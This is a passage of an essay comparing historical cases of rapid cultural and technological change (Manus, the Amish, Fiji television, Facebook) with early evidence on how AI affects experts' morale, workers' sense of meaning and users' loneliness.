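By late 1947 the base was nearly deserted. In 1946 Paliau Maloat, a former police sergeant from the island of Baluan, began a programme called the New Way. He urged people to pool their money, choose their own spouses, and treat women and the young more equally. Groups that had long looked down on each other built villages together. People hung up empty gas tanks and used them as bells to signal when to bathe, pray, work and go indoors for the night. One list of rules in Paliau's handwriting included a ban on getting angry.

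Rivers had advised officials not to introduce new customs without the islanders' consent, but the people of Manus went further and designed the new customs themselves. The Australian administration distrusted Paliau and jailed him in 1950. Some Europeans accused his movement of forcing people to take part. Schwartz and Smith report no evidence of this, though they think neighbours put strong pressure on each other. Older men lost more than others from the change, since they had gained most from the marriage exchanges.

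### Mead's case for changing everything at once

Mead concluded from Manus that changing a whole way of life quickly can hurt less than changing it slowly and piece by piece. She reasoned that the parts of a way of life support one another, so if people adopt one new practice and keep the rest, their old habits conflict with it. For example, a young man may earn wages but still owe marriage payments under the old customs. If housing, clothing, work and marriage all change together, the new habits can support one another, and fewer things in daily life remind people of the old ones.

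Her argument also depends on everyone changing together, so that parents and children learn the new rules at the same time and people keep their relatives and neighbours. In Greenland, housing, schooling and work also changed within a generation, but the young suffered badly. Mead could have replied that outsiders ran the changes there and that these divided Greenlanders by language and status. If so, control and unity matter at least as much as speed, and a fast change that people do not control would lack the advantages she described.

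### The cults in Manus

Events in Manus were less peaceful than Mead's general statement suggests. In 1947 prophets announced that the dead would soon return with ships full of manufactured goods. Anthropologists call such movements cargo cults. This one, which people in Manus called the Noise, spread to about 33 villages. People had seizures, and some threw their belongings into the sea to prepare for the new life. One prophet, Muli, killed another, Wapei. The cult collapsed within months, and some islanders later described it as temporary madness.

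Mead knew about the Noise but treated it as finished. In Part 2 of the NET Festival television film *Margaret Mead's New Guinea Journal*, she says that once it subsided, the villagers were ready for practical steps. However, a second cult had begun in mid-1952 and continued throughout her 1953 visit. Its members held secret meetings at night to talk to ghosts and laid out neat new cemeteries. Schwartz and his wife, Lenora Shargo, lived in Bunai, a village near Peri, for eight months before they found out about it in March 1954, three months after Mead had left.

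Interest in the cult was weaker in Peri than in Bunai, so Mead may have seen one of the more settled villages. But the people of Peri also hid what they knew from her, because she had told them she would describe their lives to the world. Schwartz wrote to her about the cult two years before her book appeared. He and Smith argue that because she wanted to draw optimistic lessons, she discounted evidence that Paliau was doing anything other than deliberately adopting Western values and institutions.

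By 1953 the New Way was also losing momentum. A storm had torn off part of Bunai's church roof a year earlier, and nobody had repaired it. Few people went to weekday services, and young men were gambling or leaving to work for Europeans. People had more goods than before the war, but their hopes had risen faster than their incomes, much as Durkheim would have expected.

Morale fell most when change slowed, after the government had set up a local council and eased its opposition to Paliau. This partly fits Mead's argument. A simpler explanation is that people had expected to live like Americans and had few ways to earn money.

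The cults are also relevant to the contact argument. Schwartz and Smith think people wanted the cargo partly to recover their self-worth, which in Manus depended heavily on wealth. They argue that the presence of Europeans and their possessions could have produced cargo cults even without colonial rule. If so, being outclassed can harm people without coercion. But Manus was under colonial rule at the time, so their claim is an informed judgement that the case cannot test.

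The long-term record is mixed. Paliau sat in the territory's first House of Assembly from 1964 to 1972, according to Knight. A government school opened on Baluan in 1951, according to the anthropologist Ton Otto, and decades later Steffen Dalsgaard found that Paliau's followers there still credited him with their schools and medical posts. Some old customs returned, and in 1973 Schwartz was surprised to see Paliau dancing in full traditional dress. *Wage, Trade, and Exchange in Melanesia* (1989), by James and Achsah Carrier, describes Ponam, an island off the north coast and outside Paliau's main area. Its people lived largely on money from educated relatives who worked elsewhere, and used some of it for ceremonial exchanges. They had gained schooling and cash without giving up the kind of custom that Paliau wanted to abolish.

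Paliau's movement still exists under the name Wind Nation. When Smith visited in 2015, its members hoped for freedom from work, illness, old age and death.

Manus is reasonable evidence that people can choose a rapid change and keep a functioning community. But nobody measured depression, suicide or life satisfaction in Peri, or compared its people's wellbeing with that of villages that changed more slowly, so Manus is poor evidence for Mead's claim that a rapid change hurts less than a slow one.

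### How an Amish district decides

The Amish are a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States. They live in church districts of roughly 20 to 40 families. Each district has an Ordnung, a set of rules about matters such as dress, schooling and technology. Elizabethtown College describes these rules as usually unwritten. Until about a century ago, many Amish used much the same tools as their neighbours, according to Peaceful Societies, a website at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. They began reviewing inventions more carefully as cars, electricity and telephones spread.

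The sociologist Donald Kraybill, in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), and the writer Kevin Kelly, in *What Technology Wants* (2010), describe how they make such decisions. The details vary, but a typical case goes like this:

1. A member starts using a new device, often for work. The bishop may allow a trial if the member agrees to give the device up should the church decide against it.
2. Neighbours and church leaders watch how it affects the member's family and the rest of the district. Leaders also discuss it with those of other districts.
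3. Baptised members meet twice a year, before communion, to review the Ordnung. The leaders say what they recommend, and the members are expected to reach agreement.
4. The church bans the device, accepts it, or accepts it with conditions. It may also leave the matter unsettled for years.

One minister told an interviewer that the church tries to work out how an invention "will affect us as a people, as a community". A shopper, by contrast, asks whether the device will be useful to its owner.

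Many Amish rules let people use a technology without owning it. Most Amish people may ride in a car but not own one, as Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains. A family can hire a driver to get to hospital, but cannot easily live its daily life far from its neighbours. Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s, but church leaders banned them around 1910, partly because of gossip. Later, many districts allowed several families to share a telephone in a small shed outside.

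In another compromise, a company sold Amish customers computers without internet, video or music (Michigan Public, 2013). Amish churches vary widely in what they allow. One in Montana allows electricity at home and basic mobile phones for work, according to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules*. Sutherland Institute's *Supreme Court and Amish plumbing* gives the example of a community of the very strict Swartzentruber Amish that might have to decide whether its faith permits a member to use a neighbour's phone during a fire.

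The process is collective but not very democratic. Only men can become church leaders, and the church may expel and shun a member who refuses to obey the rules. Some disagreements end in a split. The Wenger Mennonites, a related group who also drive horses and buggies, began as dissenters in a church dispute over technology, according to Penn State University Press.

### Are the Amish happier?

The psychiatric evidence is favourable but old. Janice Egeland and Abram Hostetter (1983), in *Amish Study, I*, identified 112 active cases of mental illness among about 12,500 Amish people in Pennsylvania between 1976 and 1980. Most were serious mood disorders, and they found very little abuse of alcohol or drugs. Egeland and Hostetter found cases largely through community informants and medical records, while national surveys interview random samples and pick up many people who never sought help.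 The results are therefore not directly comparable, though writers often cite the study as proof that depression is far rarer among the Amish than among other Americans.

In *Suicide Patterns in a Religious Subculture* (1986), Kraybill, John Hostetler and David Shaw estimated a suicide rate of 5.5 per 100,000 among the Amish of Lancaster County. This was about half the national rate and amounted to around one death a year. Egeland and James Sussex (1985) found 26 suicides over a century among the Amish of south-eastern Pennsylvania, nearly three-quarters of them in four extended families with a history of mood disorders. Inherited risk therefore has a large effect on the figures, so it is hard to know how much the Amish way of life protects people.

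Survey results are less consistent. Kirk Miller and colleagues (2007) found that Amish women in Lancaster County reported less stress, fewer symptoms of depression and more support from others than women in the surrounding region. Ed Diener and Martin Seligman's *Beyond Money* (2004) lists average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. Amish people surveyed in Pennsylvania averaged 5.8, the same as a sample of the richest Americans. Those surveyed in Illinois averaged 4.9, though that study questioned only 52 people.

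These figures probably make Amish life look somewhat better than it is. About 15 percent of children raised in Amish families never join the church, and studies of members leave out anyone who left because they were unhappy. Members may hide mental illness or suicide from outsiders, and a religion that values humility and acceptance may discourage complaint. Amish life also limits people's choices a good deal. Children leave school at about 14, and baptised adults who leave the church may lose contact with their families.

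The Amish also depend on the society around them. They sell furniture and food to outsiders, go to modern hospitals and hire other people's cars. A whole country could live this way only if other countries made its medicines.

Even so, their experience counts against the simplest version of the contact argument. For about a century, Amish farmers with horses have seen their neighbours' tractors do the same work much faster. If being outclassed were enough to destroy people's sense of purpose, the Amish should be in despair, but their churches keep most of their children and continue to grow. They seem to judge a farmer's work by standards other than speed. It's less clear that their way of making decisions is the reason they have done well, because they also share a religion, have large families and drink little alcohol. No study has compared similar Amish districts that reached their decisions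 in different ways.

### Television in Fiji

Television reached Nadroga, a province of Fiji, in 1995. Fijians traditionally admired large bodies and encouraged one another to eat, and doctors had reported only one case of anorexia in the country by the mid-1990s. Anne Becker, a psychiatrist and anthropologist at Harvard, wanted to know whether Western programmes would change this.

Becker and her colleagues surveyed ethnic Fijian girls in the upper years of two secondary schools. They questioned 63 girls in 1995, within a month of television's arrival, and a different group of 65 in 1998. The average age was about 17 both times. The girls answered questions about bingeing and vomiting, and completed a 26-item questionnaire about attitudes to food, on which a score above 20 suggests a possible eating disorder.

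| Measure | 1995 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Television at home | 41.3% | 70.8% |
| High score on the eating questionnaire | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| Made themselves vomit to control weight | 0% | 11.3% |
| Binge eating | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The fall in bingeing was small enough to be chance. The girls' average weight for their height hardly changed, and the researchers did not diagnose anyone with an eating disorder. In 1998, 74 percent of the girls said they felt too big or fat at least some of the time, but the researchers had not asked this in 1995.

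The researchers also interviewed 30 girls in 1998, and 77 percent said television had influenced how they felt about their bodies. Some wanted to look like the characters they watched. Others thought being slimmer would help them find a job or be more useful at home, so they may have been using television as a guide to an unfamiliar economy.

The findings do not establish that television caused the problem, although Arthur Crisp, a British specialist in eating disorders, accepted them as evidence that it had in his commentary *A tale of corruption* (2002). Comparing one place before and after an event cannot separate the event's effects from those of other changes in the same period. Becker notes that these were also years of rapid social and economic change in Fiji, and a growing cash economy could have altered girls' ambitions without television. Separating the two effects would have required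 a comparison with similar schools in a district that television had not yet reached.

The numbers are also small. Eight girls had high scores in 1995 and 19 in 1998. If two of those 19 had scored slightly lower, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Girls who had a television at home were more likely to have high scores, but once the researchers allowed for the year of the survey, this link could also have been due to chance. In the interviews, many girls said television had affected them, but people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

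The problem persisted in later surveys. In 2007 Becker's team questioned more than 500 schoolgirls, and at least four in ten said they had purged to manage their weight, according to Society for Science's *The media's dangerous influence on body image*. Some had used traditional herbs, which the earlier survey may have missed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Becker (2011), in *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji*, found that girls whose friends had more contact with the media had 1.6 times the odds of scoring in the worst quarter for eating problems, even after adjusting for the girls' own exposure. Friends tend to resemble one another, so this may not be an effect of the media. But if it is, a family that refused to buy a television could only partly protect its daughter.

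### Facebook reaches the colleges

Facebook's early expansion provides the comparison that was missing in Fiji. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted students one group of colleges at a time until it opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates when colleges gained access with a large survey that had asked American students about their mental health since 2000.

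They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. A recession, a war or a national trend towards talking about depression should affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. The colleges could differ at the start, but the method assumes that their students' mental health would have followed similar trends without Facebook.

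Mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, by an average of 0.085 of a standard deviation, which the researchers estimated was about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. The effect was larger among students whose other characteristics made them more prone to mental illness. More students also said poor mental health had affected their studies.

The researchers think the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with other students. The effect was stronger among groups likely to make such comparisons, such as students who lived off campus. Facebook also led students to think their peers drank more, although reported drinking hardly changed. The HackerNoon essay describes a similar mechanism, but with people comparing themselves with machines instead of classmates.

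The study is much stronger evidence than the Fijian surveys, but it concerns a website that students mostly used on computers, before smartphones and personalised video feeds. Newer research generally finds small effects or none. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Deactivating Facebook improved users' emotional state by about 0.06 of a standard deviation, and deactivating Instagram improved it by about 0.04. Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's growth with wellbeing in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread harm, though harm to particular groups could be missed in national averages.

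Experiments in which a few people quit may also miss part of the effect. Someone who leaves Instagram for six weeks still lives among people who use it, and may feel left out. When Facebook arrived at a college, it changed life for all its students, including those who never joined.

### Choosing together and choosing separately

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this difference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But the students would themselves pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university who took part, including themselves, give up TikTok together, and $10 for the same arrangement with Instagram.

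Both sets of answers make sense. A student who quits alone misses jokes, invitations and news, but if everyone quits, there is much less on the app to miss. Millions of people can therefore choose a product that many of them wish did not exist. Its popularity is a much weaker recommendation than it seems, because it shows only that having the product is better than being the one person without it. Parents would face the same problem with AI companions if most of their children's classmates already had one.

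An Amish district avoids this trap by deciding for everyone. No family has to be the only one without a car, and nobody who refuses a technology loses friends to it. The church also watches a trial of a device before most members depend on it, so it can change its mind fairly easily. In Nadroga, families bought televisions one by one, and by the time anyone could measure the effects on their daughters, most girls in the survey had a television at home.

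Collective decisions can also harm some people. If the older men of the Yir Yoront had been able to vote on steel axes, they might well have kept them from women. Amish teenagers who would have liked to go to high school cannot, and people in the New Way were expected to obey a bell. A group can also make a bad decision, as the villages that joined the Noise did. The argument for deciding collectively is strongest when one person's use of a technology changes life for everyone else, and weak when it mainly affects the user, as with most medicines.

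Setting and enforcing such rules is also much easier for 30 families who share a religion than for a city. Amish members know one another, and the threat of shunning makes the rules hard to ignore. A larger and more varied population would probably have to use laws, and would overrule many more people who had good reasons to disagree.

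## Early evidence from AI: overtaken experts and AI companions

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one. Since then, professional players have lived with an opponent they cannot match, and they had no say in its arrival. The change came without an epidemic or a foreign government, and they can still earn a living from the game. They are a small group, but their experience is an unusually clean test of whether being outclassed is enough to harm people.

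### Go and chess

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his world, and that he could no longer enjoy the game. The HackerNoon essay predicts this reaction from the most skilled. By the time he retired, though, Lee had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association and was older than most title winners.

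Most professional Go players kept playing after AlphaGo, and they got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A strong Go program estimated how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also more often made moves that nobody had tried in the same position before, and these moves were better than new moves had been before AlphaGo.

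Players had probably learned some of the new moves from programs, so the result does not prove that people became more inventive. Some professionals complain that openings now look alike because everyone studies the same software. The benefits were also uneven. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that younger professionals improved more than older ones once they could train with AI, much as steel axes favoured the young on Cape York.

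Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and for about twenty years nobody has had a realistic chance against the best programs. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are idle, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and a popular television series. Computers may have contributed little to the growth, but they clearly did not stop people from taking up the game.

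Go has done less well. In 2025, Myongji University in South Korea stopped admitting students to its long-running Go degree. This is hard to attribute to AlphaGo, because the number of players had been falling for decades before 2016, at least in Japan.

Neither game provides good evidence on morale. Shin and colleagues measured the quality of players' moves, which can improve even as players enjoy the game less. Top chess players have complained for years that computer preparation turns the opening into a memory test. Some now play on a professional circuit, launched in 2025, that shuffles the starting position so that memorised openings are useless. Players could make this modest adjustment because they control the rules.

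### Why a game can survive when a trade may not

People watch a chess match to see which of two humans will win. Stronger programs do not settle that, just as motorbikes do not settle who will win a marathon. Organisers ban computer help as cheating.

A translator's client usually wants the translation, and if a machine produces an equally good one for almost nothing, has little reason to care that a person could have done it. In a January 2024 survey of members of Britain's Society of Authors, 36 percent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, but the contrast with chess is still clear.

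*What Will Remain for People to Do*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the term "preference limits" for tasks, such as playing chess, that people want a human to perform even when a machine could do them. Such preferences may protect priests, actors and some carers as well as athletes, but they seem unlikely to protect many accountants.

AI's effects don't divide neatly between play and paid work, because one hobby, decompiling video games, has already failed to survive. Decompiling a game means reconstructing its source code from the finished program. Teams of volunteers took years to do this for a game of moderate size. Some wanted to run old games on new machines or preserve code that might disappear, and others liked the difficulty. The website decomp.dev showed how much of each game they had finished.

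In October 2026 the site's administrator, who uses the name Encounter, announced that it was closing because AI had "broken" the "community aspect of decompilation" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Encounter accepted that AI, with good guidance, speeds up the work, but complained that people with an AI subscription took unfinished projects, had a model complete them and gave little back to the community. Others raced to release barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. Encounter thought that watching the percentage rise had been fun when each fraction took real effort, but had become a hollow contest.

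One administrator's statement is weak evidence of how the volunteers felt, and some may have been delighted to see a favourite game finished. The closure was also partial. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site disabled its public index but will keep records of existing projects.

The decompilers were amateurs, so they had no wages to lose, but they also had no way to keep AI out. A chess site can ban engines and catch at least some of the cheats, whereas Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading. The volunteers were also making something that others wanted and had no reason to wait for. A hobby therefore seems safest when people care who did the work and can check.

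### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics lies between chess and translation, because other people use the results but many mathematicians care at least as much about understanding why a result is true. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On 6 October it released hundreds more AI-written manuscripts across many fields.

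The reactions ranged from despair to excitement. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes several of them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, said the October release had "annihilated" his field. He expected young researchers to suffer most, and feared that mathematicians would stop sharing ideas if companies could turn those ideas into finished results first. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the same medal in 2026, had predicted in July that AI would surpass humans at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, titled one of them *There's Never Been a Better Time to Go into Math*.

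Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, agrees with Sanderson. He argues that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics, and gives fifth-degree equations as an example. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind can solve them. Évariste Galois then explained why, through the symmetries of the solutions, and it was his theory that transformed algebra. Klainerman expects people to keep doing work like Galois's if machines take over work like Abel's. He already uses AI to check calculations and test examples, and would welcome a model that could complete his proofs, because he would have more time for the part he enjoys most.

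His optimism depends on AI being unable to do that part too. Klainerman calls Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible because it demoralises the young, but its effect on morale is not evidence that it is wrong. AI's success at solving famous problems doesn't show that it can invent a theory like Galois's, but a student who planned a forty-year career on the assumption that it can't would be taking a risk.

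A student is also in a weaker position than Klainerman, who has a secure post and an established reputation. Doctoral students have traditionally learned by extending other people's work, and Klainerman acknowledges that AI can now do much of this for them. Young mathematicians seem to have the most to lose from AI, whereas young Go professionals gained the most from it. This may be because mathematicians build their careers on finding things first, while Go players only have to beat other people.

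Some of the distress came from how OpenAI released the results. It published hundreds of papers at once with little explanation of their ideas, and left mathematicians to check them. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with AI help, described pressure to release results before he and his collaborator could turn the generated proofs into readable arguments. A slower release with clear credit might have hurt less, although the machines' abilities would have been the same.

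These are public statements by people who chose to speak, most of them eminent. There seems to be no representative survey of mathematicians' morale, so it is unclear whether Duminil-Copin's view or Sanderson's is more typical.

### Gans's model of lost meaning

Mathematicians became discouraged before anyone had lost a job. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offers a possible explanation in *Replaceable but Employed* (2026). Gans supposes that workers get two kinds of satisfaction from a job besides pay, one from producing something useful and the other from the difference they personally make.

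SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post about the model, explains that the second kind depends on how workers compare the result of their work with what they think would exist without them, which Gans calls the perceived fallback. Before AI, the fallback for a skilled radiologist might be a slow or careless reading of the scan. Once everyone knows that a machine reads scans well, the fallback is a good reading. The patient benefits as much as before, but the radiologist's contribution looks smaller, even if the hospital never buys the machine.

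An example with invented numbers shows what follows when wages can adjust.

| Weekly amount | Before people know of the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the worker would need if the job had no meaning | $700 | $700 |
| Value the worker places on the job's meaning | $200 | $50 |
| Wage needed to fill the job | $500 | $650 |
| Cost of running the machine | $600 | $600 |
| Cheaper choice for the employer | Worker | Machine |

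The machine originally cost more than employing a worker. It becomes the cheaper choice only because its existence makes the job less attractive and therefore harder to fill. If a contract fixes the wage, the worker bears the loss instead, up to the difference between the wage and the lowest pay they would have accepted.

In the example, the machine's developer can profit by charging the employer up to $50 a week above the running cost, because the employer's alternative is now a worker at $650. But society is worse off, because work that a contented person did for $500 now uses $600 of resources. Gans concludes that an invention can be profitable even when it lowers welfare. Developers also have an extra reason to automate tasks whose meaning the machine would remove, and these can be the more meaningful and lower-paid ones.

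Workers at firms that never adopt the machine also lose meaning, and the developer pays nothing for that loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans called it a "meaning externality" (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a deal). In that version, Gans also distinguished a machine's quality, which improves output, from its publicity, which only makes human work seem less valuable.

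The model helps to explain why chess survived. If Magnus Carlsen doesn't turn up for a match, a program cannot take his place, because the spectators came to see him. The fallback is no replacement at all, however strong the software becomes.

Gans's model depends on people comparing themselves with machines, which many may never do. A nurse who calms a frightened patient may feel useful without asking whether a robot could have done the same. SmarterArticles also notes that Gans counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration would correct. Someone who thinks people are better off knowing the truth about their own importance would judge the loss of that meaning differently.

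If Gans is right, a guaranteed income would do little about this harm. Higher pay can compensate a worker for lost meaning, leaving them no worse off overall, but it does not restore that meaning.

### What workers report

Gans's claim is hard to test because it is about people whose jobs and pay are still safe. Most surveys measure whether workers fear being replaced, and that fear may be about losing income.

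The most direct test comes from Japan, where Yamada (2026), an economist at Keio University, found that anxiety about AI reduced workers' engagement and their sense that their work was meaningful. Unhappy people may be anxious about everything, including AI, so Yamada used each occupation's exposure to automation to isolate the anxiety that came from the job itself. This method fails if exposed jobs are duller or less meaningful for other reasons, as some, such as routine clerical work, may well be.

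In Yamada's study, anxious workers were generally more likely to want to leave, but middle-aged ones tended to stay. Mental health worsened mainly among the young and the self-employed. This is some evidence against the idea that the most established people suffer first, though young and self-employed workers also have less job security.

Industrial robots have made jobs feel slightly less meaningful to workers. Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev (2024) combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries with records of robot use. According to SmarterArticles, the average increase in robots between 2005 and 2020, 389 percent, corresponded to a 3.5 percent fall in how meaningful workers found their jobs. Those robots changed what people did all day, so the result does not isolate the effect of merely knowing that a machine exists.

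A study in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026 linked fear of AI with burnout. According to *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, researchers asked 337 technology workers in China how much they worried about being replaced, how meaningful they found their work and whether they worked compulsively. A month later they asked the same people about burnout. Those who worried more tended to overwork, especially if they found their jobs meaningful, and those who overworked reported more burnout.

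This fits the idea that people most attached to their work have the most to fear, but it doesn't test Gans's model. The researchers asked about fear, meaning and overwork at the same time, so they could not tell whether fear had reduced anyone's sense of meaning. They also measured burnout only once, so they could not tell whether it had increased. People who already overwork may also be more inclined to worry about their jobs. Other research has similar limits. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* warns that most studies of how AI might lead to burnout are observational.

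Fear may also affect how people treat their colleagues. *AI与人* (张, 2026) describes a survey of workers in 18 industries led by Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University Vancouver. Probst distinguished losing a job from losing an occupation. A bartender whose bar closes can work in another one, but once machines do medical transcription, a transcriptionist may find no similar job anywhere. Workers who feared for their occupation more readily excused conduct they would normally think wrong, and admitted to more lateness and idling. The link was strong in finance and insurance, where AI could take over many tasks, and weak in forestry and construction. The survey cannot show that the fear came first, but a workplace where people cut corners and leave others to cover for them is less cohesive even if everyone keeps a job.

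Some evidence suggests that AI reaches pleasant tasks early. A paper by Jaspreet Ranjit and colleagues, presented at a conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026, found that tasks which give workers a sense of agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI. SmarterArticles' *Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) quotes their fear of "a loss of meaning and ownership in day-to-day work". The finding matches Gans's prediction about which tasks developers choose, but a simpler explanation is that language models are good at drafting and generating ideas, which many people enjoy.

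### AI companions and loneliness

AI can also take a friend's place in conversation, so it might weaken communities even where jobs are secure. In 2026 Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

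Chatbots may make people lonely, but lonely people also have more reason to try one, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Shyness or a recent move could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. About 93 percent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced human friends for most of this generation.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion app reduced people's loneliness immediately afterwards about as much as talking to another person did, mainly because they felt heard. This is a real benefit, but the finding covers only the minutes after a conversation.

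The benefit mostly disappears over several weeks. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 first-term university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry. Those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, but the chatbot helped no more than the journal. In a month-long trial with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, but a month of regular use brought no detectable improvement in psychological or social wellbeing.

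The trial that journalists most often cite as proof of harm is weaker evidence than they suggest. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT daily for four weeks, varying whether they used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had. Participants who spent more time with it were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so this result is a correlation, like Gallup's. They did randomise the type of conversation, and discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended chat did. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one was better or worse than going without.

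A chatbot's effect on wellbeing can depend more on what it is designed to do than on the underlying technology. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed to give psychotherapy, in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by about half among users with depression, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. Some of the difference probably came from getting any help at all, since the waiting group got none.

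On this evidence, a few weeks with a general chatbot neither cures loneliness nor causes much of it in an average adult. The trials cannot show what happens to someone who grows up confiding in one from the age of twelve. They also miss effects on people who don't take part, as do the experiments in which a few people quit social media. A teenager whose friends all spend their evenings with AI companions will find fewer people to talk to, whether or not that teenager uses one. Detecting this would require comparing whole schools or towns.

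### What people fear and what they feel

Americans expect much worse effects from AI than the trials have found so far. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), a survey of American adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 69 percent said AI would weaken bonds between people a lot or somewhat. Asked to choose between two statements, 64 percent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 percent agreed that it would help people find more purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. A second survey by the centre, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), found similar fears about jobs.

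The choice of statements probably affected the answer. One described AI replacing people in most tasks and the other AI removing routine work, so respondents were judging two different futures as well as two effects. When the researchers asked more neutrally how confident people were that others would keep their motivation and purpose, 46 percent were not confident, 15 percent were confident, and the rest took neither position.

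In the same survey, people gave milder answers about their own experience. By then 65 percent of adults used a chatbot or similar tool every week. Most users were generally positive and said that AI had helped them learn things, create something better than they could have made alone, or prepare for a difficult conversation. But about half said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using it, 39 percent felt they were becoming too dependent on it, and 22 percent had at times felt manipulated.

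The harms that users described, such as feeling lazy, were much milder than the loss of purpose they predicted. People may exaggerate dangers to others, as they seem to when they say that everyone else needs a job. It is equally possible that the harm has not arrived yet, since most of these users still had the jobs and friends that they expect AI to threaten. The survey results can't show which explanation is right, because respondents were predicting a future in which AI does most tasks but describing a present in which it does not.

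## What the cases share and how far they apply to benign AI

Go players and mathematicians have encountered AI more capable than they are, but AI has not yet changed how most people live. Any forecast of a wider transition therefore depends on the older cases and on how closely AI resembles them. In the table, coercion means that somebody used force, law or threats to bring about the change. The last column rates the evidence that the change itself, rather than something that came with it, caused the effect.

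| Case | Speed | Coercion | Collective control | Income | Roles or standing lost | Replacement roles | Hurt most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simbo, about 1900 | Sudden ban | High | Low | Unclear | Raiding and the work around it | Few | Childless couples | Weak; disease fits better |
| Steel axes, Cape York | Years | Low | Low | More goods | Older men's authority | Unclear | Older men | Weak |
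| Greenland from 1950 | One generation | Moderate | Low | Up | Hunting | Wage jobs, the best held by Danes | Young men born after 1950 | Strong on harm, weak on cause |
| First Nations, British Columbia | Generations | High | Varied by band | Low | Institutions, language | Varied by band | Youth in bands with little self-government | Moderate |
| Eastern Cherokee payments | Months | None | High | Up | None | Not needed | Accident victims in payment months | Moderate |
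| Russia, 1990s | 2–5 years | Low | Low | Down sharply | Secure jobs, old skills | Few | Men in mid-career | Strong on deaths, moderate on speed |
| East Germany, 1990s | 1–4 years | Low | Partial | Up | A third of jobs | Some | Older workers | Moderate |
| China, 1990s | Gradual, but sudden for state workers | Moderate | Low | Up | Jobs for life | Some | Poorest third | Moderate |
| Marienthal, 1929–32 | Months | None | None | Down by three-quarters | Mill work | None | Poorest families | Moderate |
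| Plant closures, Denmark | Sudden | None | None | Down somewhat | A job | New jobs for many | Dismissed workers | Strong |
| Retirement | Sudden | Varied | Individual choice for most | Down somewhat | A job | Respected status | People forced out | Moderate |
| Manus, 1946–53 | Under 10 years | Low | High | Up a little | Older men's hold on exchanges | New village institutions | Older men | Weak |
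| Amish | Slow | Within the church | High | Steady | Few | Not needed | Members who disagree | Weak |
| Television, Fiji | 3 years | None | Low | Unclear | Few | Not needed | Teenage girls | Weak |
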